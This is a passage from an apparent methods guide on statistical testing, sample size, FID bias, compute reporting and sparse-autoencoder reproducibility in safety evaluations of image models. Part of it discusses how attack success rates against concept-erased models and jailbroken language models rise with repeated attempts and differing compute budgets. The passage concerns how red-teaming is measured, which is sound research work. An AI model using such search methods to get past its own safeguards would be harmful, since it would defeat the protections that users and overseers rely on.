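Both results can be correct because one is the average score and the other is the number of positive images, meaning those that score at least 0.20. If the intervention raises many scores from 0.05 to 0.10, the average goes up but the count stays the same. In this experiment, the average was 0.107 with the control and 0.142 with the intervention, both below the 0.20 cutoff.

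The published interval also understates the uncertainty. A rough t-interval for six scenes is about −0.004 to 0.073, which includes zero. This conversion is only approximate because the published interval is lopsided, but it suggests that six scenes are too few to show whether the chosen intervention raises the average more than the random control does. The random control raised the average by 0.045 over the edited model without any intervention, and the chosen intervention added another 0.035, so more than half of the total rise also occurred with a random change.

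This experiment supports the claim that, in six types of scene, the intervention raised the detector's average score slightly more than a random intervention did. It doesn't show that the intervention produced recognisable springers more often. It also doesn't show that the two were equally effective, because the interval for the difference in positives extends to at least 13 percentage points.

Totals alone are sometimes enough to show a significant difference. In another test on the same 48 cat units, one way of choosing what to inject gave 21 positives and another gave 8. If no unit was positive under both, the p-value would be 0.024, and any overlap would make it smaller. When the totals are closer, a paper needs to report the four-way table or, better still, the result for every unit.

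### How many images a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size. For two independent groups of images with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of images per method for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To distinguish 10% from 5%, this is 7.85 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 images per method.

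| True unsafe rates | Images per method |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,100 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

It takes more images to detect that a method has halved a low rate of unsafe outputs than a high one. A method that improves on an already good predecessor therefore has to be tested on more images than the predecessor was.

A paired design needs fewer images if the models tend to fail on the same units. To compare failure rates of 10% and 5%, it needs about 155 pairs if every failure of the better model is also a failure of the worse one, and about 440 if their failures are unrelated. A small pilot can show which case is closer to the truth. The choice of test matters less. Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact McNemar test needed about 113 pairs for 80% power and the mid-p version 104, averaged over a range of cases with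 a true difference of 15 percentage points.

All these figures hold only if the units are independent. If each prompt contributes five images and the intraclass correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and the required sample rises from 430 images to about 950.

With 48 images per method, an unpaired test has a power of about 15%, meaning a 15% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 5%. To be significant, the observed gap would have to be at least 10 percentage points, twice the true one, so small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate the difference. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating power before an experiment to decide how many runs to make, and Chandrahas's library does this calculation for two proportions.

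### Many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 5% of the time when there is no difference. Shi and colleagues ran 134 audits, intervening at two places in the network for each of 67 combinations of a concept and an erasure method. If no intervention had an effect, 134 valid tests at the 5% level would produce 6.7 false positives on average, whether or not the tests were independent.

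Their main table shows the better of the two results for each combination. When two independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$$

or almost twice the stated level. The two audits share the same prompts, seeds and detector, so their results are probably positively correlated, and the true figure probably lies between 5% and 9.75%. At 9.75%, about 6.5 of the 67 combinations would pass by chance.

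The published results are well above that. The audits passed in 22 combinations with one choice of location, 37 with the other and 40 with at least one. The required 20-point margin over the random control also makes a pass by chance much rarer. So selecting the better result can't explain the overall finding, but it could explain some of the narrow passes.

Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 134 tests, the threshold is 0.05/134, or 0.00037, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. An exact McNemar test needs at least 13 discordant pairs, all going the same way, to pass at that level, so seven against zero would not be enough. The fresh cat test doesn't need this correction because it was a single comparison under a protocol that Shi and colleagues fixed in advance.

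Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with 0.05/$m$, the next with 0.05/($m$−1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method aims instead to keep the expected share of false positives among the results that pass below a chosen level $q$. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one with $p_{(i)} \le iq/m$, and passes that one and all the smaller ones. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. For five p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.048 and 0.30, with $q$ at 5%, Holm's method passes the first two and Benjamini-Hochberg passes the first three.

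| Method | Thresholds | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 for each | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 3 |
| Holm | 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025, 0.05 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 0.01 for each | 1 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction suits a survey of many concepts, where a few false positives do little harm. The Holm correction is better when one significant result could become a paper's main claim, such as "this erasure method can be broken".

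The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the team made, including those left out of the paper. Chandrahas compared all 36 pairs in a published table of nine language models and applied Holm's method. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, were no longer significant, though each would probably have passed as a single test. He had only the totals, so he couldn't pair the answers, and a paired analysis might have confirmed some of the gaps. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) shows why papers should state the number of tests clearly. It refers to six McNemar tests but divides the 0.05 significance level by three, for a threshold of 0.0167. Dividing by six would give 0.0083. The smallest of its three reported p-values, 0.0046, would still pass, but a value of 0.01 wouldn't.

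Papers often report many p-values without correcting for multiple comparisons. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) used 48 paired t-tests to compare its method with an earlier one, and 33 gave p-values below 0.05. If the two methods performed equally well, about 2.4 would be expected on average, so the new method very probably has some advantage. Without a correction, though, readers can't tell which of the 33 results to trust.

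Correcting for multiple comparisons can't fix tests that were invalid to begin with. Each of the 134 Wilcoxon tests used at most 40 images, all from four prompts for one type of scene. If the prompt were the independent unit, a one-sided sign-flip test on four prompts couldn't give a p-value below 1/16 (0.0625).

A minimum effect size rules out differences that are statistically significant but too small to matter. With 100,000 images per model, a difference between 4.0% and 4.2% has a p-value of about 0.02, though few users would notice it. Shi and colleagues set a margin of 20 percentage points, which they applied to the observed difference. Showing that the true difference is at least 20 points is a stricter requirement, because the whole interval would have to lie above 20. In the fresh cat test, the observed gain of 14.6 points fell short of the margin, but its interval of 4.6 to 24.6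 includes values on both sides of 20.

### Claims that nothing changed

Papers on concept erasure usually claim that the edit removes the concept and leaves other images as good as before. A p-value above 0.05 for the difference in those other images doesn't support the second claim, because a small or noisy experiment will usually produce one even if the edit made them worse.

While developing their audit, Shi and colleagues tried 15 features per location instead of 10. The average score rose from 0.085 to 0.096 on 40 images (p = 0.31), and they called the two settings indistinguishable. The test didn't detect a difference, but that doesn't show that the settings perform equally well.

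To show that two methods are practically equal, a team has to choose a margin $\delta$, the largest difference it would consider unimportant, before the experiment. It then tests whether the true difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $-\delta$ or lower and one against a difference of $+\delta$ or higher. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that range. When only a loss of quality matters, one of the two tests is enough.

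In Jing and colleagues' video experiment, the new method and the baseline would count as equivalent with a margin of 5% of the baseline score, but not with a margin of 2%. On the main measure, which describes how a video changes over time, the new method scored 0.0018 higher than the baseline's 0.0770 (p = 0.17, 95% interval −0.0007 to 0.0042). The matching 90% interval is about −0.0003 to 0.0038, or −0.4% to +4.9% of the baseline. Jing and colleagues describe the overall score as on par with the baseline, but they didn't set a margin, and choosing 5% now would mean fitting the margin to the result.

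Equivalence tests often need large samples. If two models both have a true unsafe rate of 5%, a test needs about 2,000 independent images per model to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than 2 percentage points.

### Why FID depends on the number of images

Many claims about image quality use FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. A neural network called Inception turns every image into 2,048 numbers. The researcher computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of those numbers for a set of real images ($r$) and a set of generated ones ($g$), and then

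$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is zero if the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and it grows as their means and covariances become more different.

With a finite number of images, the score is too high on average. The first term squares the difference between means, so random error in the sample mean increases it on average, by $\operatorname{Tr}(C_g)/N$ for $N$ independent images. Errors in the covariance matrix, which has about two million distinct entries, also inflate the second term. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the total bias is close to $K/N$, where $K$ depends on the model.

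Small samples can greatly inflate FID. In tests for *M3-Score* (2026), a set of measures for artificial X-ray images, the average FID on the same data fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the sample size increased up to 500 images. Repeated draws of the same size agreed closely, with a spread of only 3.6% of the mean at 100 images. A narrow error bar from repeated runs can therefore still be far from the true value.

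Larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that FID was on average 0.66 higher with 25,000 images than with 50,000. If the bias follows $K/N$, then $K$ is about 33,000, and the same model would score about 2.6 higher with 10,000 images than with 50,000. A paper that compares its own FID from 50,000 images with a competitor's published FID from 10,000 could report that gap as an improvement.

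Equal sample sizes remove most, but not all, of this problem, because $K$ differs between models. Chong and Forsyth trained two image generators with the same architecture and found that their ranking depended on the number of images used. Their conclusion that no comparison using ordinary FID is reliable seems too strong for closely related models. In the comparison of 25,000 and 50,000 images, the gap varied little between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the ranking stayed the same. *ScaleErasure* (2026), a concept-erasure paper, tuned its settings with 500 images, repeated the comparison with 10,000, and found the same trends. The problem is more worrying when an erasure method makes images less varied, because this reduces $\operatorname{Tr}(C_g)$, which could give the edited model a smaller bias and make its score look better than it should.

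Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to compute FID for several sample sizes, plot the scores against $1/N$, and extend the line to zero, where the sample would be infinite. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version, which splits the images into one third and two thirds, doubles the FID of the larger part and subtracts the FID of the smaller. For example, if the true FID is 10 and $K$ is 60,000, then 10,000 images would score 16 on average and 20,000 would score 13, and 2 × 13 − 16 gives 10. The paper also proposes more accurate corrections, one of which was about as accurate with 10,000 images as Chong and Forsyth's method with 50,000.

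FID scores also depend on the code used to compute them. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work showing that different ways of resizing images can lead to very different scores. Researchers who claim unchanged quality should compute both FIDs themselves, with the same code, the same real images and the same number of generated ones. They can then repeat the comparison on several separate sets of seeds to get an interval for the difference, and check the interval against a margin. FID describes a whole set of images, so the paired tests for single images don't apply to it.

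### Whether to use tests at all

There is a good case for reporting intervals and leaving tests out. Two different methods almost never have exactly the same unsafe rate, so a test of "no difference" tests a hypothesis that nobody believes. The result depends heavily on the number of images, and the 5% cutoff is arbitrary. In the transplant example, two versions of one test gave p-values of 0.070 and 0.039, so the choice of version determined whether the result was "significant". An interval shows how large the difference might be, and usually also shows whether a test would have found a significant difference.

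However, many readers look only at whether an interval includes zero, which turns it back into a test. Intervals can also suggest more certainty than the data support. In the springer experiment, the interval excluded zero partly because resampling six scenes underestimates the uncertainty. A sign-flip test on the same scenes makes the small sample's limits clear, because its p-value can't go below 0.031. Some decisions, such as whether an erased concept counts as recovered, also need a fixed rule, and an interval doesn't provide one unless the team says in advance how it will use it.

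The most useful practice is to report the difference and its interval before the p-value, as Chandrahas's library does by default. For the cat experiment, the result might read "7/48 against 0/48 in six scene types, a difference of 14.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 24.6, exact McNemar p = 0.016, both assuming independent images)".

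## Reporting compute and the number of attempts

The tests in the previous section compare models on one image per unit. Many safety teams instead search for an image that shows the unwanted content, and count the unit as a success if any attempt produces one. The success rate then depends on how many attempts the team allows per unit, so readers need that number to interpret the rate.

Another team can also use compute figures to see what hardware and time it would need to repeat the work, and readers can use them to check whether two methods had similar resources.

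### How success grows with attempts

If every attempt on a unit succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 1% chance of success per attempt, which becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts, even though no single attempt is more effective.

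Shi and colleagues ran one such search on edited image models, covering 67 combinations of a concept and an erasure method. The search tried 24 sampler settings on each unit. The mean success rate was 0.04 with only the default setting and 0.39 when they kept the best of the 24 results for each unit. A paper could report either figure as the ASR for the same models and units.

With $p = 0.04$ and $k = 24$, the formula predicts 0.62. The observed figure is lower mainly because some units have a higher chance of success per attempt than others. If half the units have an 8% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 4%, but at least one of 24 attempts succeeds for 86% of the first half, which is only 43% of all units. In the extreme case, where 4% of units always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate stays at 4% however many attempts are made.

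Shi and colleagues' results vary in this way. At the default setting, the mean success rate was 0.09 for objects and nudity, 0.02 for copyrighted characters and logos, and 0.00 for artistic styles. Applying the formula to each group separately and then averaging lowers the prediction from 0.62 to about 0.49. Results also differ widely within groups. The best-of-24 rate for cats was 1.00 with one erasure method and 0.08 with another.

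Two other assumptions, that the attempts are independent and that they are equally likely to succeed, may fail. The 24 attempts on a unit share a prompt and a seed, so similar settings probably succeed or fail together, which lowers the best-of-24 rate. Some settings may also work better than the default, which would raise the rate.

Changing only the generation seed gives a similar result. Friedrich and colleagues' clean-data model produced unsafe images 15.6% of the time, so the formula predicts that 93% of prompts would give at least one unsafe image in 16 attempts. The actual figure was about 43%. The formula shows why the number of attempts matters, but a team that wants a best-of-$k$ rate has to measure it.

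A single attempt can also make a model look safer than it is. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the language model Llama 2-7B and used the language model Qwen3-30B as one of their judges. By that judge's count, no request succeeded with one response each, but half succeeded at least once when they sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request. If each response had a 0.7% chance of success, about half the requests would succeed at least once in 100 responses, and a test with one response to each of the 50 requests would find no successes 70% of the time.

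How much repeated attempts raise the success rate depends on how the rate varies between prompts, not only on the average for one attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmful prompts on a language model at different temperatures. The average one-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. If one prompt's success rate rises from 0% to 3%, the average hardly changes, but the prompt now has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

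### False alarms accumulate too

If a detector wrongly flags 3% of clean images and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one image in 52% of sets of 24 clean images. A best-of-24 rate of 0.39 could then come entirely from false alarms. The 3% rate is hypothetical, but false alarms did occur in Shi and colleagues' search, where a detector scored all-black images as successes. A check for flat images changed the best-of-24 rate but not the strict rates of their other methods.

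Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection step, rather than the judge's accuracy on single responses. For images, a team could run the same 24 settings on prompts that shouldn't produce the concept and report how often the search still counts as a success. It could also ask people to check the selected images, since the detector is most likely to be wrong about those.

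Researchers also have to report how they decide whether a search succeeded. If they run the detector on all 24 images, the search succeeds when at least one is positive. If they use a separate scorer to select one image and run the detector only on that one, the success rate can be lower but never higher. Chouldechova and colleagues plot the two versions as separate curves.

### Which success rates can be compared

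Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. A one-attempt rate and a best-of-24 rate also measure different things, so a significance test on the difference can't make the comparison fair.

Shi and colleagues list a budget for each search they ran. The table shows each search's budget and its mean success over the same 67 combinations. The last two rows are attacks from earlier papers.

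| Search | Extra information | Compute per unit | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default sampler setting | None | 1 generation | 0.04 |
| Shi and colleagues' intervention | Directions taken from the original model | 1 generation | 0.21 or 0.40, depending on where it intervenes |
| Best of 24 sampler settings | None | 24 generations | 0.39 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | The original model's image for the same unit | About 400 backward passes | 0.42 |
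| Concept Inversion | 25 reference images | 1 generation, after 5,000 training steps per combination | 0.66 |

(A backward pass computes gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the result.)

The table doesn't show which of these searches are better. Concept Inversion has the highest rate, but it also learned from pictures of the concept. The best-of-24 search used 24 times as many generations per unit as the intervention. Shi and colleagues rightly group the searches by access and make full comparisons only within a group.

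Even within their "same-access" group, the methods are equal only at test time. The default sampler needs no preparation, but the intervention needs directions from the original model. Finding them is part of an audit that took about 1.5 hours on four A100 graphics cards per combination. This preparation matters to someone who wants a single image, though someone who prepares once and then makes thousands can reasonably ignore it.

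The units of compute in the table are also hard to convert. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and each attempt needs one of each, then 400 attempts take as much compute as 1,200 forward passes. A 50-step image with ordinary guidance takes 100 forward passes, because the denoiser runs with and without the prompt at every step. By this count, UnlearnDiffAtk uses about as much compute as 12 generations, half as much as the sampler search. But Shi and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk took 1.2 hours per combination and the sampler search took 0.23. Batching and repeated checks for success might explain some of the difference. A paper should therefore report attempts, gradient computations and time on the same hardware.

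Changing the number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the language model Vicuna. Rewriting, with up to 25 responses per request, led DeepInception, with one response, by 32 percentage points. When each attack was allowed at most five responses per request, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their differences are statistically significant, though a swing of 82 points on 50 requests is very unlikely to be chance.

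The best way to avoid a mismatch is to report success for every budget up to the maximum. If a team saves all $K$ attempts on a unit and $s$ of them succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts includes a success is

$$1 - \binom{K-s}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}$$

For a unit with 3 successes in 24 attempts, this gives 12.5% for one attempt, 52% for five and 100% for all 24. Averaging over units gives a curve of success rate against number of attempts, and another team can compare its own result at the number of attempts it used. If the search stops at the first success, the team can record the number of that attempt instead and plot the share of units that had succeeded by each attempt.

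### Comparing erasure methods at equal cost

Erasure methods also take compute, which a label such as "training-free" can obscure. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) use that label for their method in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. But to prepare it for a broad concept such as violence, they wrote 400 prompts with matching harmless versions and generated four images from each, which makes 3,200 images if every prompt had its own harmless version. At the 2.63 seconds per image that Kil and colleagues measured on an RTX 3090, this would take about 2.3 hours, longer than the 1.7 hours that Tu and colleagues list for retraining with ESD. The timings come from different machines and settings, so the two methods may well need similar amounts of compute.

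Generation can also take up to 50% longer when a prompt matches the unwanted concept, because the method then runs the denoiser three times per step instead of two. ESD adds no time per image after retraining. A paper should therefore report the one-off preparation time and the added time per image separately. For example, a hypothetical method that needs no preparation but adds 1.3 seconds per image would add less time in total than 1.7 hours of retraining for the first 4,700 images, and more after that.

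Results copied from another paper usually can't be matched for compute. Cai and colleagues took the figures for three of the methods in their main table from an earlier paper, and marked them clearly. One of these figures looks like a copying error. The overall rate of inappropriate images for Safe Latent Diffusion is 35.6%, the same as for the unprotected model, although six of Safe Latent Diffusion's seven category rates are below 23%. Rerunning even a small part of a copied comparison would catch mistakes like this and put both methods on the same hardware.

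Tuning also counts toward a method's compute budget. A team that tries 50 settings for its own method and one for a competitor's has given its own method a larger budget, even if the final runs use the same compute. In *Show Your Work*, a 2019 paper on language processing, Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed plotting the expected best validation result against the number of settings tried. They found published comparisons where a different budget would have changed the conclusion. An image-safety paper can include the same plot, or at least state the number of settings tried for each method.

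### The compute ledger

Early calls for compute reporting came from concern about cost and energy. Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated both for several language models in their 2019 paper *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. In one project they examined, training a single model took 120 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics card working for one hour), but the whole project took about 240,000 GPU-hours over 4,789 training runs. Reporting only the final run would have left out almost all the compute.

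A table with one line per item makes such omissions visible. The right-hand column contains the entries for the UnlearnDiffAtk runs in Shi and colleagues' paper.

| Line | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Type and number of cards | A100 |
| Memory | Memory per card and peak use | 40 GB per card in the main audit; peak use not given |
| Precision | 16-bit or 32-bit | 16-bit image generation |
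| Software | Versions of the driver and main libraries | Not given |
| Time per run | Mean and range | About 1.2 hours per combination |
| Number of runs | Runs in the final results | 67 |
| Total | GPU-hours | 1.2 × 67 = 80 |
| Tuning and failed runs | GPU-hours, including abandoned work | Not given |
| Evaluation | Generating and scoring the test images | Not listed separately |
| Energy | Kilowatt-hours and how the team measured them | Not given |

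Shi and colleagues also report that this search takes 46 seconds per unit. The 67 combinations have 1,858 test units in total, so the search should take about 24 GPU-hours, less than a third of the reported 80. Loading models or generating extra images might account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it. Another team would need to know which figure to plan for before repeating the search.

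The 80 GPU-hours cover only one comparison method. The other published timings give a larger figure.

| Part of the study | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| The audit itself | 1.5 hours × 4 cards × 67 | 402 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 1.2 hours × 67 | 80 |
| Concept Inversion training | 1.1 hours × 67 | 74 |
| Sampler search | 0.23 hours × 67 | 15 |
| Total | | 571 |

The audit's 1.5 hours is elapsed time, so the calculation multiplies it by four cards and assumes that all were busy throughout. It also assumes that 1.5 hours covers both versions of the audit for each combination. If it covers only one, the audit took about 800 GPU-hours. The total leaves out making the edited models, the development experiments and the later tests on new scenes.

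Tuning and evaluation can easily take more compute than the runs in the main table. Shi and colleagues tried seven intervention strengths on up to 40 validation units, generating as many as 280 images, before generating up to 40 test images at the chosen strength. One of their controls used 16 random directions for every test unit in both versions of the audit, for a total of about 59,000 images. Generating these would take about 21 GPU-hours at the speed implied by the sampler search.

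Compute totals should include failed runs, because those runs also used compute and reporting them can help other researchers avoid the same problems. In the first run of the sampler search, a software discrepancy made some settings produce nearly blank images, and Shi and colleagues had to regenerate those images. A job scheduler can automatically record the start time, end time and exit status of every run, which is more reliable than reconstructing total compute before a deadline.

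### Energy

A team can measure energy by logging each card's power draw during a run and adding it up over time. The team should say whether the figure covers only the graphics cards or the whole machine, and whether it includes cooling. A team without measurements can multiply GPU-hours by the card's maximum power to get an upper limit for the cards alone. The 40 GB A100 comes in 250-watt and 400-watt versions, which would use at most 20 and 32 kilowatt-hours, respectively, over 80 GPU-hours.

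Averages from other studies are a poor substitute for a study's own energy figures. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell measured many kinds of models in *Power Hungry Processing* (2024) and found that image generators used an average of 2.9 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 images. In Shi and colleagues' sampler search, each image took about 1.2 seconds, so even a 400-watt card would have used at most 0.14 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 images. Model size, image size and batching can all contribute to such a gap. Carbon estimates are more uncertain because they also depend on how the local grid generates electricity. Papers should therefore report energy use beside any carbon figure, so that readers can redo the conversion.

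### When repeats are too expensive

Small laboratories often cannot run every experiment five times. At 6 GPU-hours per combination, five runs of an audit like that of Shi and colleagues on all 67 combinations would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, not counting new edits.

One option is to study fewer methods or concepts. With the same 402 GPU-hours, a team could audit 22 combinations three times each instead of 67 once. It would learn less about which concepts are hard to erase, but it could begin to distinguish real differences from chance. This is a good choice when the paper's main claim is that one method beats another.

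A team could also repeat only the main comparison. Four more runs on five combinations would add 120 GPU-hours, or 30%, to the audit's compute. Shi and colleagues used five combinations similarly, running all their higher-access searches on those five and only some on the full set. The team should choose the combinations before it sees their results and repeat both methods the same number of times. The measured spread applies to those five combinations, so the team shouldn't put the same error bars on the other 62.

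The option that needs the least compute is to make a narrower claim. A team with one edited checkpoint can use its remaining budget to test new prompts and seeds, then report how that checkpoint behaves without claiming that the method is safer in general. This gives up the claim that most researchers want to make, but a precise result about one model is more useful than a general claim that a second edit might overturn. If the team also releases the checkpoint, the code and the result for each unit, other laboratories can add the missing repeats.

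Of these, repeating the main comparison is usually the best use of a limited budget because it tests the claim that readers are most likely to rely on. The single runs on other concepts can stay in the paper as exploratory results. Generating fewer images per run can free up budget for some of the repeats. Dropping the random controls to save money is a mistake, because without them a team can't tell whether its search found the concept or only produced images that the detector misclassifies.

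## Repeating interpretability results across seeds

A team that repeats an erasure experiment with new seeds gets several values of one quantity, such as the ASR, and can calculate their spread. Interpretability research studies what a model computes internally, and its result is often something other than a number, such as a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to nudity, or a circuit, which is a small set of connected components that carries out one task. A second run may find a different direction or circuit, so a team needs a rule for when two results count as the same before it can measure how well the result repeats.

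### Sparse autoencoders and unsafe concepts

Much of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from inside a model, turns it into a longer list of numbers $z$ that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Each position in $z$ is a feature. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder direction, determines which activations switch it on. Its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder direction, is what it adds to the rebuilt vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$, usually with an extra term that revives features that have stopped firing. An older design uses ReLU, which sets only negative numbers to zero, and adds an L1 penalty on the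 size of $z$ to keep it sparse.

The objective rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't specify which features to use. Training from different random weights can therefore produce different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAEs to suppress objects and styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained one SAE for styles and one for objects on activations from all 50 denoising steps. For each concept, they selected the features whose share of the total activation differed most between prompts with the concept and prompts without it. During generation, their method multiplies those features by a negative number whenever they fire strongly. An average of 1.9 selected features per object was enough for a simple classifier to recognise the objects at most denoising steps. A method that depends on so few features could fail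 if another training run didn't learn them.

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) adds labels during training so that one chosen feature learns to fire for each concept. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also trains on concept identity, but spreads the separation across the whole dictionary. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected nudity 9 times with two SAEmnesia features suppressed, compared with 18 times for SAeUron. If the methods were equally good and the detections independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

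Cywiński and Deja average their main SAeUron results over five seeds, and Cassano and colleagues give standard deviations over four, but it is unclear from either description whether the seeds changed the SAE or only the images. In SAeUron, the seeds most likely changed only the images, since there was one SAE for each kind of concept.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Two SAEs can contain the same features in a different order, so comparing feature 12 in one with feature 12 in the other is meaningless. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match the features first. A team can do the same as follows:

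1. Train several SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the SAE's training seed.
2. For two of them, compute the cosine similarity $u \cdot v / (\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert)$ between every decoder direction $u$ in one and every decoder direction $v$ in the other.
3. Pair the features one to one so that the average similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this, and SciPy provides an equivalent in `linear_sum_assignment` with `maximize=True`.
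4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the encoder directions.
5. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

An invented example shows why the pairing rule matters. Dictionaries A and B each have three features, and the table gives the cosine similarities between A's features and B's.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
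| A2 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The best one-to-one pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Only the first pair reaches 0.7, so one feature in three is shared. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour instead pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so two in three are shared. Paulo and Belrose found that the matching rule made almost no difference to their results, but readers can't know whether this holds for another paper unless that paper includes the check.

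A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so the cutoff allows fairly loose matches, but it is still far above chance. SAEmnesia's dictionary has 20,480 features for activations with 1,280 dimensions, and the closest of 20,480 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.11 with it.

### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and found that they shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features each on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell with more features or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

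Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often features reappear across SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, using the same data in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with that feature's was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

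The average reappearance rate was about 75%. This is also the share of one dictionary's features that an average second dictionary would contain, so it is comparable to the 42% and 30% reported by Paulo and Belrose. The higher figure doesn't contradict theirs, because these dictionaries were smaller, the model was different and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

Other types of SAE gave different results on the same layer. (JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and explained variance measures reconstruction quality.)

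| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

A team that chose among these by reconstruction alone would pick the least stable one. Many features are neither stable nor unstable, including 38% of those in the last row. More training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

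Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make different runs settle on the same features by adding a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights:

$$\lambda\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\right)$$

On Pythia-70M, with three seeds and Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the penalty raised the share of live features that matched from under 2% to about 35%. But it also shrank about 90% of the features to nothing. With $k = 40$, 16,384 features were live without the penalty and 1,699 with it. Two percent of 16,384 is about 330, and 35% of 1,699 is about 600, so the number of shared features roughly doubled, a much smaller gain than the rise in the share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare their SAE with a small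 one trained without the penalty, which would have tested this.

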